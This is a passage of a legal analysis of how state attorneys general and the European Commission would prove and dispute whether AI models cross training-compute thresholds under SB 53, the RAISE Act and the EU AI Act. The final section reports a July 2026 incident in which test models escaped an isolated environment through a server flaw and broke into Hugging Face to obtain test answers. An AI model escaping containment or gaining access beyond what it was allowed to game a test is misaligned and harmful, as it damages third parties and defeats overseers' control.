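The court nonetheless quashed the subpoena as too broad. The subpoena demanded records on all hosts in the state, although the housing law applied mainly to large cities and the tax rules exempted occasional rentals. An attorney general who demanded the training records of every model the Seattle company had built would risk the same result. A demand limited to language models that took more than, say, 5 × 10^25 operations would be safer. The court rejected Airbnb's complaint about the burden of complying because Airbnb gave no specifics, and a developer whose logs are already in a database would also have trouble showing a burden.

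One investigation could serve both states, because California law allows its Attorney General to pass evidence to prosecutors in another state who are responsible for investigating the same unlawful activity, if they agree to keep it confidential.

Since April 2026, some companies have also been able to challenge state subpoenas in federal court. The US Supreme Court allowed a religious non-profit to bring a federal challenge to a New Jersey subpoena for its donors' names without waiting for a state court to enforce it, according to Sidley's *Supreme Court’s First Choice Decision May Expand Federal Court Options*. The law firm calls the holding narrow because it rested on the freedom to associate privately. Training logs identify no donors or members, so a developer would need to show a different constitutional injury. A suit could still delay enforcement. In June, the non-profit was asking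 a federal judge to block the subpoena, according to Bloomberg Government's *NJ Pregnancy Center Renews Subpoena Fight Post SCOTUS Ruling* (2026).

### Which evidence is strongest

| Evidence, strongest first | What it can prove | How the developer can attack it |
|---|---|---|
| Training logs and scheduler records | The number of operations and the dates | They mix in crashed runs or other models |
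| Internal compute budgets and reports | What the company intended and believed | Plans changed, or the figures were rough |
| Staff testimony | What the logs mean and what the company left out | The witness has a grudge or saw only part of the work |
| Cloud and chip invoices | The most compute the company could have used | Other projects used the chips |
| Securities filings | Revenue, affiliates and total spending | They rarely give figures for one model |
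| Model cards | Generality, release date and developer | They rarely mention compute |
| Outside estimates | Grounds for an investigation | Wide margins of error and guessed inputs |

Training logs rank highest because an expert can recalculate the total from them without guessing utilisation. Suppose the Seattle model is dense, with 500 billion parameters, and the logs record 2 million pre-training steps of 16 million tokens each. That makes 3.2 × 10^13 tokens, and the architecture formula gives

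6 × 5 × 10^11 × 3.2 × 10^13 = 9.6 × 10^25 operations.

The company told the journalist the truth about pre-training, but separate logs show that during reinforcement learning the model generated 5 trillion tokens and trained on 1 trillion of them. Generation took 2 × 5 × 10^11 × 5 × 10^12 = 5 × 10^24 operations, and training took 6 × 5 × 10^11 × 10^12 = 3 × 10^24. Together with pre-training, the total is 1.04 × 10^26. The company's figure was below the threshold only because it left out reinforcement learning, which both statutes name.

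Scheduler records show which job ran on which chips and when. They are useful mainly as a check on the logs. If they show that a job ran on 10,000 chips for three weeks but it appears in none of the logs the company handed over, investigators can ask for that job's logs.

It is easier to use invoices to show that a company stayed below the threshold than to prove that it crossed it. If all its invoices cover 25 million hours on H100 chips, the company could not have exceeded 8.9 × 10^25 operations with 16-bit numbers, even at full speed, and the state can probably end its investigation. If they cover 100 million hours, the chips would have performed about 1.4 × 10^26 operations at 40% utilisation, but the model is above the threshold only if it accounted for more than 70% of them. The state can also subpoena the cloud supplier, which usually has less reason to distort the figures unless it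 has invested in the developer.

Internal budgets and reports are further evidence of what the company knew. The company would find it very hard to explain away a slide shown to its board stating that the finished model took 1.04 × 10^26 operations. A budget from before the run is weaker evidence, since the company may have stopped the run early.

Staff can explain why the company counted operations the way it did. But SB 53's whistleblower provisions, which also bar developers from using contracts to silence safety staff, apply only to frontier developers. If an engineer reports 1.1 × 10^26 operations and the true figure is 0.98 × 10^26, below the threshold, the company can say that SB 53 never protected the engineer. California's general whistleblower law is safer for the engineer because it protects employees who reasonably believe they are reporting a violation.

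Securities filings are most useful for proving revenue, because executives face liability for misstating revenue in them. The state may need these filings or the company's accounts, since it can't count on getting tax returns. In *Baldwin*, the trial court ordered the firms to hand over their financial records but not their tax returns.

### A notification to the European Commission

If the Seattle company also sells its model in the EU, it should already have given a regulator there the training compute figure that the states want, because a model trained with close to 10^26 operations is at about ten times the EU threshold.

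The Commission probably could not share the notification with a state attorney general, because Article 78 of the AI Act requires it to protect trade secrets and confidential business information. The article allows sharing with regulators outside the EU that have a confidentiality arrangement with the Commission, but neither California nor New York appears to have one. A request under the EU's public access rules would probably also fail, because those rules protect commercial interests.

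But Article 78 restricts the authorities that receive the information, not the company that supplied it. An attorney general can subpoena the company's own copy, and the company could not easily argue that a document it wrote for one regulator is too secret to give to another.

The EU notification would be strong evidence but not conclusive. Suppose it reports 1.1 × 10^26 FLOP, including 1.5 × 10^25 used to generate private synthetic data. The EU counts that compute, but it is unclear whether the states' statutes do, and without it the total is 9.5 × 10^25, below the states' threshold of 10^26. The figure may also be an estimate made before training, which is allowed to be off by 30%. The company's description of its method could therefore be more useful than the total, because it lists what the company included. A company that gave the EU a higher figure than it gave the public would at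 least have to explain the difference under oath.

### Expert testimony

An expert would have to calculate the number of operations from the records, and judges in both states can exclude unreliable expert testimony. California's leading case is *Sargon Enterprises v. University of Southern California* (2012). A small maker of dental implants claimed lost profits of between about $200 million and more than $1 billion, which its expert estimated by comparing the company with the largest in the industry. The California Supreme Court upheld the exclusion of the testimony as speculative. Under the decision, judges must check whether the material an expert relies on reasonably supports the expert's conclusion.

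An expert who multiplies logged tokens by parameters should easily pass the admissibility test. A court is more likely to exclude an expert who infers compute from benchmark scores, because that method, like the one in *Sargon*, estimates a figure for one company from data on others that may differ from it. California also limits when experts can present hearsay about the facts of a case as true. If an estimate depends on a news report that the company used 35,000 chips, the state needs a witness or a document to prove that number.

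New York courts admit expert testimony only if experts in the field generally accept the method behind it, a test that comes from the federal case *Frye v. United States* (1923). The two standard formulas should qualify, since developers, researchers and the European Commission all use them. New York's highest court also looks at how the expert applied the method. In *Parker v. Mobil Oil* (2006), about a petrol station worker's exposure to benzene, it accepted that experts can estimate exposure with mathematical models but rejected opinions that described the worker's exposure only in general terms. Testimony that the Seattle model "must have" passed 10^26 because it performs so well would be too general in the same way.

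The judge, not the experts, should decide what the statute counts as training compute, because that is a question of law. This includes whether to count the compute used to generate tokens for reinforcement learning. In the Seattle case, both sides' experts might agree on every number and leave only that question for the judge.

### Trade secrets and missing records

Developers treat parameter counts and data sizes as valuable secrets. California law recognises a privilege for trade secrets, except where it would conceal fraud or cause injustice, and courts usually order disclosure under restrictions when the other side needs the information. Here the secret is the fact in dispute, so the state clearly needs it. A California official who improperly reveals private business information during an investigation commits a misdemeanour, and the court in *Baldwin* added a protective order that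 shielded the records from public requests. These rules still let the Attorney General use the evidence in court, so the company would have to ask the judge before trial to seal the sensitive parts.

Lost records are a more serious problem for the state. Neither act requires a developer to keep its logs or its compute calculation, and the rule about keeping redacted information does not apply to a company that publishes nothing. The Seattle company could lawfully delete its logs after 90 days under an ordinary storage policy. It must stop deleting them once it can reasonably foresee a lawsuit, so an attorney general would first send a letter demanding that the company preserve its records.

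If the company deletes logs after that point, courts in both states can penalise it and infer that the logs would have hurt its case. If it innocently deleted them earlier, the state has to reconstruct the total from invoices, saved copies of the model and testimony. The state can count the parameters in the model, but it needs other evidence for the number of training tokens.

The state might then ask the court to shift the burden of proof to the developer. In *Wolf v. Superior Court* (2003), a dispute over profits from *Who Framed Roger Rabbit*, a California appeals court favoured putting the burden on Disney because Disney alone controlled the financial records. A developer also has sole control of its logs. But the court reasoned that the risk of incomplete records should fall on the party with a duty to keep them, and SB 53 creates no such duty. The argument seems more likely to succeed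 against a company that sells in the EU, where the Commission expects providers to document their estimates, although a state judge might not give weight to a foreign regulator's expectations.

### Defences

The Seattle company's best defence is to exclude the 5 × 10^24 operations spent generating text during reinforcement learning and include only the 3 × 10^24 from that stage that changed the model's parameters. Its total would then be 9.9 × 10^25, just below the threshold. The state's argument is stronger, because the statutes count "computing for" reinforcement learning, and the model has to generate text before it can learn from it. The defence would be stronger if the disputed operations had produced synthetic data before pre-training.

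A company might also argue that it trained several models, none of them above the threshold. Suppose it pre-trains a base model with 8.5 × 10^25 operations and makes two versions from it, one for programming and one for medicine, using another 10^25 on each. The company performed 1.05 × 10^26 operations in all, but each version took only 9.5 × 10^25, so on the plain reading neither is a frontier model. If the company instead trains the medical version from the programming version, the medical version took all 1.05 × 10^26 operations and exceeds the threshold. The state would need records, not just product names, to show which saved copy each version started from.

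The statutes' good-faith exemption covers only statements, so it does not excuse a missing framework or report. Good faith is therefore a weaker defence than developers may expect, though an honest mistake would still make a settlement more likely.

A company could argue that the law is too vague to enforce, because the statutes set an exact threshold of 10^26 operations but don't fully define how to count them. It would have to wait for an enforcement action to make this argument. In the Airbnb case, the New York Supreme Court refused to consider vagueness at the subpoena stage because the attorney general had not yet tried to enforce the laws against anyone. Courts also usually judge vagueness on the facts before them, so a developer at 5 × 10^26 operations cannot complain that the treatment of synthetic data is unclear if it is covered either way. The complaint would be fair from a developer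 at 1.01 × 10^26, but courts tolerate more uncertainty in business regulation than in criminal law.

SB 53 also does not apply where it "strictly conflicts" with a developer's contract with the federal government. A company that trained a model for a defence agency might argue that its contract forbids it to disclose anything about the training. That argument would more plausibly excuse the company from publishing particular details than from complying with the whole law.

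### From suspicion to judgment

California's case against OpenAI shows how quickly a state can act when coverage is not in dispute. After the company's models hacked Hugging Face in July 2026, the Attorney General announced an investigation in August and served a subpoena in late September, according to the California Attorney General's Office's *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026). The state sued in mid-November. The California Attorney General's Office's *It’s the Golden State, not the Wild West* (2026) alleges that OpenAI misled and endangered the public by testing advanced models without adequate safeguards. Scripps News' *California AG calls OpenAI a ‘public nuisance’ in new lawsuit* (2026) reports that the suit claims public nuisance and deceptive statements about safety. Such claims do not require the state to prove how many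 operations went into training a model, so an attorney general who can prove actual harm or deception may prefer them to a dispute over the 10^26 threshold.

The Seattle case would go more slowly. In May 2027 the researcher publishes the estimate, and an engineer contacts California's Attorney General. In June the state demands that the company preserve its records and subpoenas both the company and its cloud supplier. The supplier's invoices arrive in August and show 100 million chip-hours, too many to rule the company out. The company objects to handing over its logs, and the lawyers negotiate until November, when the state asks a court to enforce the subpoena. The court grants the request in January 2028, with a protective order, and the company appeals.

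By then the state may have little time left to sue. California generally allows only one year to sue for a statutory penalty, and SB 53 doesn't set a different deadline, so a claim over the report missing since March 2027 could expire in March 2028. The state could argue that the violation continues for as long as the report is missing. More cautiously, it could ask the company to agree to extend the deadline, or sue in February 2028 on the evidence it has and obtain the logs through the lawsuit. New York allows three years for most statutory penalties and six for suits under section 63(12).

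Suppose the state sues and receives the logs in the summer of 2028. The experts agree that the total is 1.04 × 10^26 operations if generation is included and 9.9 × 10^25 if it is not. Since nobody disputes the facts, the judge can rule on coverage without a trial, perhaps in early 2029. An appeal could take until 2030, when the model would probably be long out of date.

Most companies would settle before then. The Seattle company could pay a reduced penalty, publish a framework and agree to treat its later models as covered. New York's attorney general can accept a written promise to stop the violation instead of suing. If the company breaks that promise, the breach counts as initial proof that it violated the law, and the company would have to produce evidence to the contrary.

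## What courts have decided in earlier designation disputes

As of early December 2026, no court appears to have ruled on whether the AI Act, SB 53 or the RAISE Act covers a particular model or developer. The Commission has not announced any designation that a provider could challenge, and California's suit against OpenAI does not depend on the compute threshold. The RAISE Act does not take effect until January 2027. The closest precedents come from two EU laws on online platforms and a US law on financial companies, all of which let an authority designate companies or services for extra duties.

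A company that wants to overturn a Commission designation sues in the General Court, the lower of the EU's two main courts. The losing side can appeal to the Court of Justice, but only on points of law.

### ByteDance and the gatekeeper presumption

The EU's Digital Markets Act (DMA) places extra duties on gatekeepers, large companies whose platforms other businesses depend on to reach customers. Like the AI Act, it presumes that its extra duties apply above certain numerical thresholds. The General Court's *Bytedance v Commission* (2024) lists the main ones as either a market value of €75 billion or annual EU turnover of €7.5 billion, plus 45 million monthly users and 10,000 business users in the EU.

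ByteDance, which owns TikTok, notified the Commission in July 2023 and argued that it should not be designated a gatekeeper. The Commission rejected its arguments and designated it that September. In court, ByteDance accepted that it had passed the thresholds. TikTok had 125 million monthly users in the EU, almost three times the minimum. But ByteDance argued that its EU turnover was low, that most of its market value came from China, and that many TikTok users also used rival platforms. It also claimed that it only had to raise doubts about the presumption, after which the Commission should have opened a full market investigation.

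The court dismissed ByteDance's case in July 2024. It held that ByteDance had the burden of proof and that raising doubts was not enough, because a company must show "with a high degree of plausibility" that the presumption is in question. The evidence need not be numerical, but it must relate directly to the presumption.

The court also found that the Commission made a legal error by treating ByteDance's EU turnover as irrelevant. It upheld the decision anyway, because the error could not have changed the result. An AI provider could likewise prove that the Commission wrongly ignored one of its benchmarks and still lose if the rest of the provider's evidence was weak.

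ByteDance appealed in September 2024. At the hearing in May 2026, its lawyer said that 70–80% of TikTok users also used other platforms (Foo, 2026, *TikTok challenges EU 'gatekeeper' status at Europe's top court*). The Commission's lawyer replied that some groups of users might still depend on TikTok.

*The DMA's first opinion, and the case law it walked past* (Schrepel, 2026) reports that in October Advocate General Biondi, who advises the Court of Justice, proposed dismissing the appeal. Biondi kept the high standard and wrote that a company's arguments must be "genuinely compelling, with no easily identifiable weaknesses". The Court does not have to follow this opinion and does not appear to have ruled yet. Schrepel searched 1,061 judgments for the phrase "high degree of plausibility" and found it only in the ByteDance judgment, so the standard rests on a single decision that is still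 under appeal.

### A test borrowed from another law

The European Commission took the rebuttal test in its AI Act guidelines almost word for word from the DMA, including the word "manifestly". The sentence that puts the burden on the provider also closely follows the DMA's preamble.

The DMA and the AI Act both let a company present "sufficiently substantiated arguments" that it is "exceptionally" outside the class, but only the DMA's rebuttal clause contains the word "manifestly". Under the DMA, the Commission can reject arguments immediately if they fail that test. A company that passes gets a market investigation, but its arguments may still fail there. The AI Act has no such second stage.

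A provider could therefore argue that the Commission had imported a strict test that the legislature left out of the AI Act. Biondi's opinion gives this argument some support. According to Schrepel, Biondi called the General Court's use of "exceptionally" to explain the standard "unfortunate", which suggests that the high standard depends mainly on "manifestly". The Commission could answer that the AI Act requires a provider "to demonstrate" its case, and that a provider should need at least as much proof to win an exemption as a platform needs to win an investigation. This argument seems stronger, so a provider should probably prepare to meet at least the ByteDance standard.

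The Toronto company's rebuttal might not meet the required standard, because the Commission would easily see that reinforcement learning could raise the model's score above the forecast.

Biondi also concluded that a company must submit all its rebuttal evidence with its notification and cannot add to it in court. The AI Act likewise refers to arguments presented with the notification. The Toronto company notifies before it trains its model, so on this reading it could not use the finished model's test results in court. It would need to send them to the Commission first, which the Commission's FAQ allows, and hope for a new decision.

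### Services that passed the thresholds and escaped

Other companies have rebutted the DMA's presumption. In September 2023, the Commission designated 22 services, but seven others that had passed the user thresholds avoided designation. The Commission immediately accepted the arguments for Gmail, Outlook.com and Samsung's web browser. It opened market investigations into Apple's iMessage and into Microsoft's Bing search engine, Edge browser and advertising service, and decided in February 2024 not to designate any of them.

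Microsoft had argued that Bing was tiny compared with Google Search, and Apple that iMessage was small compared with other messaging services in Europe. An AI provider whose model is far behind the best would have more legal support for a similar argument, because the AI Act defines high-impact capabilities by comparison with the most advanced models. But Apple and Microsoft had no gatekeeper duties for these services during the five-month investigation, whereas an AI provider has its full duties while the Commission considers a rebuttal.

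Competitors may also challenge a decision not to designate. Opera, a Norwegian browser company, sued over the Commission's decision not to designate Microsoft's Edge, and Microsoft joined the case on the Commission's side. The General Court gave judgment in September 2026. According to InfoEUROPA's *Sentencia TGUE. Asunto T-357/24 (Opera Norway v Commission)* (2026), one issue was whether the decision concerned Opera individually, which a company must usually show to challenge a decision addressed to someone else. An AI developer that wanted to contest a competitor's exemption might not know about it, since the Commission does not have to publish its decisions on rebuttals.

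### Zalando, Amazon and the user threshold

The Digital Services Act (DSA), the EU's law on online platforms and illegal content, imposes its strictest duties on services with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU, about a tenth of the population. It has no rebuttal procedure, so a company can dispute the user count or the type of service, but it can't avoid these duties by showing that its large platform is harmless.

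Zalando, a German online shop, disputed the Commission's count of its users. It sells its own goods and those of other companies, and only the second activity makes it an online platform under the DSA. The Commission counted more than 83 million users, but Zalando said only about 30 million should count, based on other sellers' share of its sales. The General Court sided with the Commission in September 2025, according to the Court of Justice of the European Union's *The General Court dismisses Zalando’s appeal* (2025). Zalando could not separate the users who had seen other sellers' information from those who had not, so the Commission could treat all of them as having seen it. Zalando said it would appeal, according to Gazette.ie's *Court dismisses Zalando’s EU challenge*.

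The Commission might cite the Zalando judgment against an AI provider with poor records. Suppose a provider trains two models on the same chips, and its records show only their combined total of 1.4 × 10^25 FLOP. The provider says the larger model took 8 × 10^24 FLOP. The Commission could try to attribute the total to the larger model until the provider proves otherwise. The comparison is imperfect because Zalando showed some products on the same page whoever the seller was, so a visitor could easily have seen another seller's information, whereas compute used to train one model did not also train the other. Still, the judgment helps the Commission more than anything in SB 53 or the RAISE Act helps a state when a developer has lost its logs.

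Amazon had itself reported more than 45 million users, according to Pingen (2025), in *Designation of Amazon as VLOP Was in Line with Fundamental Rights*. It therefore challenged the law itself, arguing that the threshold and the duties attached to it violated its fundamental rights.

The General Court dismissed the case in November 2025. The Court of Justice of the European Union's *Amazon's action against the Commission's decision designating the platform Amazon Store* (2025) explains that the court agreed the duties interfered with Amazon's freedom to conduct a business, since they could be expensive and technically complex. But the court held that the legislature had broad discretion and could reasonably conclude that platforms above 45 million users might pose systemic risks to society. Amazon said it intended to appeal, according to RTÉ.

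A similar challenge to the 10^25 threshold would probably fail too, especially since the AI Act lets providers rebut the presumption. A provider's best argument would be that the figure is out of date, because the compute used for the largest models has grown severalfold each year. The DSA's threshold, by contrast, follows the EU's population, which changes slowly. A court could reply that the Commission can raise the compute threshold.

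### How the Commission must adopt a counting method

Platforms designated under the DSA pay for their own supervision, in proportion to their monthly users. To set the fees for 2023, the Commission used a common method and data from two analytics companies rather than the platforms' own figures, because the platforms had counted users in different ways. It attached the method to each fee decision, and TikTok and Meta sued over their decisions.

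In *TikTok Technology v Commission* (2025), the General Court accepted that the Commission could use a common method and outside data. But it annulled the fee decision because the Commission had adopted the method in the wrong kind of legal act. The DSA required the Commission to set out the detailed method in a delegated act, which national experts and the EU's legislators can scrutinise before it takes effect. The Commission argued that the attachment setting out the method merely explained its reasoning, but the court disagreed because the document was general and applied to every platform.

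The annex on training compute in the AI Act guidelines looks similar, because it is general and detailed and affects whether a model crosses a legal threshold. Article 53(5) of the Act also lets the Commission adopt delegated acts on how providers measure and calculate items in their technical documentation, including training compute. A provider could argue that the Commission should have set its counting rules through a delegated act.

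The fee ruling does not make the annex invalid. The DSA required the Commission to set the fee method in a delegated act, while the AI Act only allows it to adopt a delegated act on measurement. The fee method also determined what each platform had to pay, whereas the guidelines do not bind providers. A provider probably could not challenge the guidelines directly, since EU courts generally hear challenges only to acts with binding legal effects.

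A dispute would more likely arise when the Commission applied the annex to a particular model. Suppose a provider used 9.5 × 10^24 FLOP to train a model and 1.5 × 10^24 to generate private synthetic data for it. Under the annex, the total is 1.1 × 10^25, and the Commission designates the model because the provider did not notify. The judges would have to decide for themselves whether the "computation used for its training" includes generating data, so citing the annex would not be enough for the Commission to win. The Commission would probably win anyway, because the Act's preamble mentions synthetic data. Its case would be weaker if the total exceeded 10^25 only because of samples the provider had discarded, which the preamble doesn't mention.

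The guidelines restrict the Commission more than providers. In *Dansk Rørindustri v Commission* (2005), a dispute over cartel fines, the Court of Justice held that the Commission cannot depart from its own published guidelines in an individual case without giving reasons compatible with equal treatment. A provider that distilled a small model from a large one and left the large model's compute out of its count, as the annex allows, could rely on this principle if the Commission tried to fine it.

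A company that wins on procedure may also get little immediate relief. In the TikTok case, the court annulled the fee decision but kept it in force until the Commission corrected the problem, for up to 12 months after the judgment became final, because TikTok's duty to pay was not itself in doubt. A court might do the same if the Commission used the wrong procedure to designate a model that belonged in the class.

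### ChatGPT as a search engine

On 31 August 2026, the Commission designated ChatGPT as a very large online search engine, making it the first chatbot designated under the DSA (Stanciuc 2026, *ChatGPT becomes the first AI chatbot designated under the DSA*). It designated Reddit and Roblox as very large online platforms the same day. ChatGPT had reported 159 million monthly users, more than three times the threshold, while Roblox had only about 48 million.

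With a number that high, OpenAI would have little reason to dispute the count. It could more easily argue that a chatbot that writes its own answers is not a search engine, a question on which no court appears to have ruled. A provider could similarly argue under the AI Act that its model is not general-purpose.

The DSA designation covers ChatGPT as a service, whatever model runs it, so OpenAI could replace the model without affecting the designation. It does not classify any OpenAI model as having systemic risk under the AI Act, which would require a separate classification for a model from a new pre-training run. The Commission could still use ChatGPT's user figures as evidence of reach under Annex XIII to designate a model below the compute threshold.

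The Commission has also been more open about designations under the DSA. It publishes a list of them, which it updated in August to include ChatGPT (Peers, 2026, *Digital Services Act*), but it has not yet published the equivalent list of AI models.

### MetLife and review of a US agency

Neither California nor New York has an agency that can designate AI models, but a federal case shows how an American court might review a designation. After the 2008 financial crisis, Congress created the Financial Stability Oversight Council, a group of regulators that can place a financial company under Federal Reserve supervision if the company's distress could threaten the country's financial stability. The council designated the insurer MetLife for this supervision in December 2014, and MetLife sued the next month.

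In *MetLife v. Financial Stability Oversight Council* (2016), Rosemary Collyer, a federal judge in Washington, rescinded the council's designation of MetLife. She accepted that MetLife was the kind of company the law allowed the council to designate. But she found that the council had departed from its 2012 guidance, which called for assessing how vulnerable a company was to financial distress. The council had instead assumed that MetLife was in distress and examined only the consequences, without acknowledging the change. Collyer also faulted the council for assuming that other firms would suffer serious losses without estimating them, and for refusing to consider what designation would cost MetLife.

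The government appealed but dropped the case in January 2018 under a new administration. No higher court ruled on Collyer's reasoning, and other judges do not have to follow it.

The part about guidance would probably carry over best to AI, since it rests on the general rule that US agencies must explain a change of policy. If a federal agency promised to judge models by their benchmark scores and then designated one for its popularity, it would have to explain the change. The principle is close to the one in *Dansk Rørindustri*. Whether the agency also had to weigh the cost to the developer would depend on the law that gave it the power to designate.

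A federal agency's rules for counting compute might carry less weight than they would have in 2016. In *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo* (2024), the US Supreme Court ended the practice of courts deferring to an agency's reasonable reading of an ambiguous law. Unless Congress had given the agency authority to define training compute, a judge would decide independently whether the term included synthetic data.

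A developer in California is in a different position from MetLife, because there is no official decision for a court to review.

### Duties during a lawsuit

| Service or company | Designated | First judgment | Time between them | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ByteDance (TikTok) | September 2023 | July 2024 | 10 months | Upheld |
| Zalando | April 2023 | September 2025 | 28 months | Upheld |
| Amazon Store | April 2023 | November 2025 | 31 months | Upheld |
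| Facebook Marketplace | September 2023 | June 2026 | 33 months | Annulled |
| MetLife | December 2014 | March 2016 | 15 months | Rescinded |

ByteDance got a faster judgment because the General Court agreed to expedite its case. In return, ByteDance had to drop some of its arguments.

Suing does not suspend a Commission decision. To have it suspended, a company must request interim relief and show that it has a plausible case and would otherwise suffer serious and irreparable harm before the judgment. The judge also weighs this harm against the public interest. ByteDance argued that the DMA would damage its business and its efforts to innovate, according to Macfarlanes' *First DMA ruling EU court upholds ByteDance's gatekeeper designation*. The court refused ByteDance's request in February 2024, and the company's duties began the next month.

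Amazon did better at first. It asked the General Court to suspend two duties, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Issued General Court interim ruling in Amazon lawsuit against European Commission*. In September 2023, the court suspended one of them, the duty to publish a database of its advertisements. The Court of Justice reversed that decision six months later. It accepted that Amazon would probably suffer serious and irreparable harm, but gave more weight to the public interest in the DSA's protections.

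An AI provider would probably find interim relief even harder to get. It shares most of its safety information with the AI Office in confidence, so it could not easily claim that compliance would reveal secrets to competitors. The Commission would argue that suspending the duties could leave a dangerous model without proper supervision. A provider would have a better chance of suspending an order to withdraw its model from the market, since it might never win back the customers it lost.

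The Federal Reserve supervised MetLife until the judgment, although it had not yet finished the stricter standards that would have applied to insurers.

These delays matter more for AI models than for platforms, which can stay in business for decades. If the Commission designated a model in January 2027 and the case took as long as Zalando's, the first judgment would come in May 2029, when the model would probably be obsolete. The General Court annulled Facebook Marketplace's designation a year after the Commission had withdrawn it, according to Euronews' *EU court partially sides with Meta in blow to European Commission* (2026). The court also ruled on the designation of Stripchat, an adult video site, after the Commission had ended it. InfoEUROPA's summary, *Sentencia TGUE. Asunto T-134/24. Technius LTD/Comisión* (2026), indicates that the judges considered that the site's owner still had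 an interest in the outcome.

The provider of an obsolete model could have such an interest too, because annulling the designation might remove the basis for a fine. If the Commission had designated the model under Annex XIII, requesting a reassessment would usually be a quicker way to leave the class. But the provider can make that request only after six months and has little more than two months to sue, so it would have to decide whether to sue before it could request a reassessment.

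## The same coverage disputes under both designs

No court has yet decided who is covered, so this section compares the two designs by applying both to the same five hypothetical disputes. The disputes take place in 2027, when New York's law is in force, and involve developers with $3 billion in annual revenue, well above the states' $500 million threshold. Because the states' compute threshold is ten times the EU's, three of the disputes use one model for the EU and a model ten times larger for the states.

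### A developer that says nothing

Suppose a company in Austin releases a language model worldwide without notifying the Commission, publishing a framework or registering in New York. An outside researcher estimates that training took 1.4 × 10^26 operations, give or take a factor of three, so the true figure is probably between 4.7 × 10^25 and 4.2 × 10^26. The whole range is above the EU threshold, but part of it is below the states' threshold. The Commission can therefore be fairly sure that the company should have notified it, while a state attorney general can only suspect that the model is covered.

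In the EU, the AI Office would normally start by requesting information, which Lawfare describes as the first of three powers designed to escalate. The Commission must establish that training took more than 10^25 FLOP. The company must then disprove the presumption that its model is covered if it wants to avoid the duties. Those duties have applied since the model crossed the threshold, so each month the company fails to report the model adds to what the Commission can punish. The dispute ends with a designation and probably a fine, and the company can challenge both in the EU courts.

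In California, the attorney general acts first by issuing a subpoena and must prove every element of coverage. If the researcher is right, the full duties have applied to the company from the start, but it can keep ignoring them until it settles or a judge rules. In New York, DIGIT, the office that runs the state's register, could act before the attorney general by calling a hearing about the missing disclosure statement.

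### Two defensible counts

A provider uses 9.2 × 10^24 FLOP to train a model and another 1.5 × 10^24 to generate private synthetic data, most of which it throws away. The model exceeds the EU threshold only if the data generation counts, which brings the total to 1.07 × 10^25. A second developer, working at ten times the scale, has the same problem with the states' threshold. Its total is 9.2 × 10^25 FLOP without the data generation and 1.07 × 10^26 with it.

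The first provider knows how the Commission counts, because the annex to the guidelines includes discarded data in the count. It can notify the Commission while reserving the right to object to the count. It can also choose not to notify and risk a fine, but the Commission would then have to persuade a court that its method fits the Act. In the meantime, the Commission would treat the provider as subject to the full duties. A final ruling by the Court of Justice would settle the method for every provider in the EU.

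The second developer can choose the lower count, conclude that neither state law covers it and tell nobody. It then carries out no duties unless an attorney general finds out, sues and persuades a judge that generating data is part of training. A trial judge's ruling would bind only the parties, so the next developer could still choose the lower count until an appeals court published an opinion. In New York, DIGIT could try to settle the question sooner with a rule. The burden of an unclear definition therefore falls mostly on the state in California, rather than mostly on the developer as in the EU.

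### A model below the threshold that matches the best

Suppose a model trained with 8 × 10^24 FLOP performs as well as the best on the market. In the EU, the Commission has to act first and show that the model's capabilities or impact are equivalent to those of the most advanced models. Until it does, the provider has only the basic duties for general-purpose models. The dispute ends when the Commission designates the model or drops the matter.

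An equally capable model at 8 × 10^25 operations is far above the EU threshold, so the Commission does not need to designate it. In California and New York, nobody can bring it under the frontier laws. An attorney general could subpoena the training records, but confirming the figure would end the investigation into coverage.

This case is likely to become more common. LawAI, a legal research institute, expects more efficient algorithms to soon produce models below 10^26 operations that are more capable than today's best, according to its page *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting*, which also sets out proposals for amending SB 53. If better algorithms cut the compute needed for a given capability by two-thirds each year, matching a model that took 5 × 10^26 operations would take 1.7 × 10^26 after one year and 5.6 × 10^25 after two.

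LawAI proposes that frontier developers should report incidents involving any of their foundation models, regardless of how much compute was used to train them. This would cover a small, capable model from a company that has also trained a very large one. It would not cover models from a company that has never trained one with more than 10^26 operations, even though that company might have the most efficient algorithms.

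### A model above the threshold that is well behind the best

A provider trains a model with 1.3 × 10^25 FLOP, and it turns out to be mediocre. In the EU, the provider acts first by notifying the Commission and attaching a rebuttal. It must prove that the model presents no systemic risk, and it must meet the full duties until the Commission accepts its arguments.

A mediocre model trained with 1.3 × 10^26 operations counts as a frontier model in both states, and its developer cannot ask for an exemption. The duties are more flexible, because a large frontier developer writes its own framework and sets the capability levels at which it will take extra precautions. It can therefore plan only light testing for a model well below those levels. A provider in the EU can ask to be removed from the class altogether but may wait months for an answer, while a developer in either state knows at once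 that it has to comply.

### A model that never leaves the company

An investment firm in San Francisco trains a general language model with 2 × 10^26 operations. Only the firm's analysts use it, including some in a New York office.

The state laws apply because the firm has trained the model. The firm has all the duties of a large frontier developer except the transparency report, which is due only on release. New York's law also requires a connection to the state, and the firm's analysts there are probably enough. If they all worked in San Francisco and the firm had trained the model there too, New York's law would not apply.

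The AI Act applies to models on the EU market, and the European Commission counts some internal use as being on the market. The firm might be covered if it uses the model to manage European clients' savings, because the model would then be essential to a service for others. If it trades only its own money, it is probably outside the Act and need not notify anyone. It could even argue that it is not a provider and that the AI Office therefore cannot demand its records.

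The states' advantage here is smaller in practice than in law. Outsiders cannot test an unreleased model or read its documentation, so an attorney general would probably learn of the firm's model only from an employee or after an accident.

#### The July 2026 escape

OpenAI's accident in July 2026 involved an unreleased model of this kind. The company was testing how well its models could carry out cyberattacks, with the filters that normally block such activity turned off. It kept the models in an isolated environment, where they could install software only through an intermediary server. According to OpenAI (2026), the models found a previously unknown flaw in that server and used it to reach the internet. They then inferred that Hugging Face might hold the answers to the test and broke in to get them. According to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026),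 they ran their own code on 41 of Hugging Face's production servers and could read 956 secrets stored in OpenAI's systems.

Two models were involved. OpenAI had released one, GPT-5.6 Sol, to the public on 9 July, after the models had started misbehaving but before the break-in at Hugging Face. The other was a more capable research prototype that OpenAI says it never intended to release.

It is unclear whether the AI Act covers the prototype. The Commission told MLex (2026) that internal use such as this testing might count as placing a model on the market, and that it would assess each incident separately. Lagodinsky, a member of the European Parliament who helped to negotiate the Act, replied, "That is not enough for legal certainty". Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, identifies four readings of the Act that could include internal models, though it finds that they are not obviously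 covered. One reading would cover a developer that makes an internal system available for its own use in the EU. That reading would not cover the prototype if OpenAI had run the tests only in the United States.

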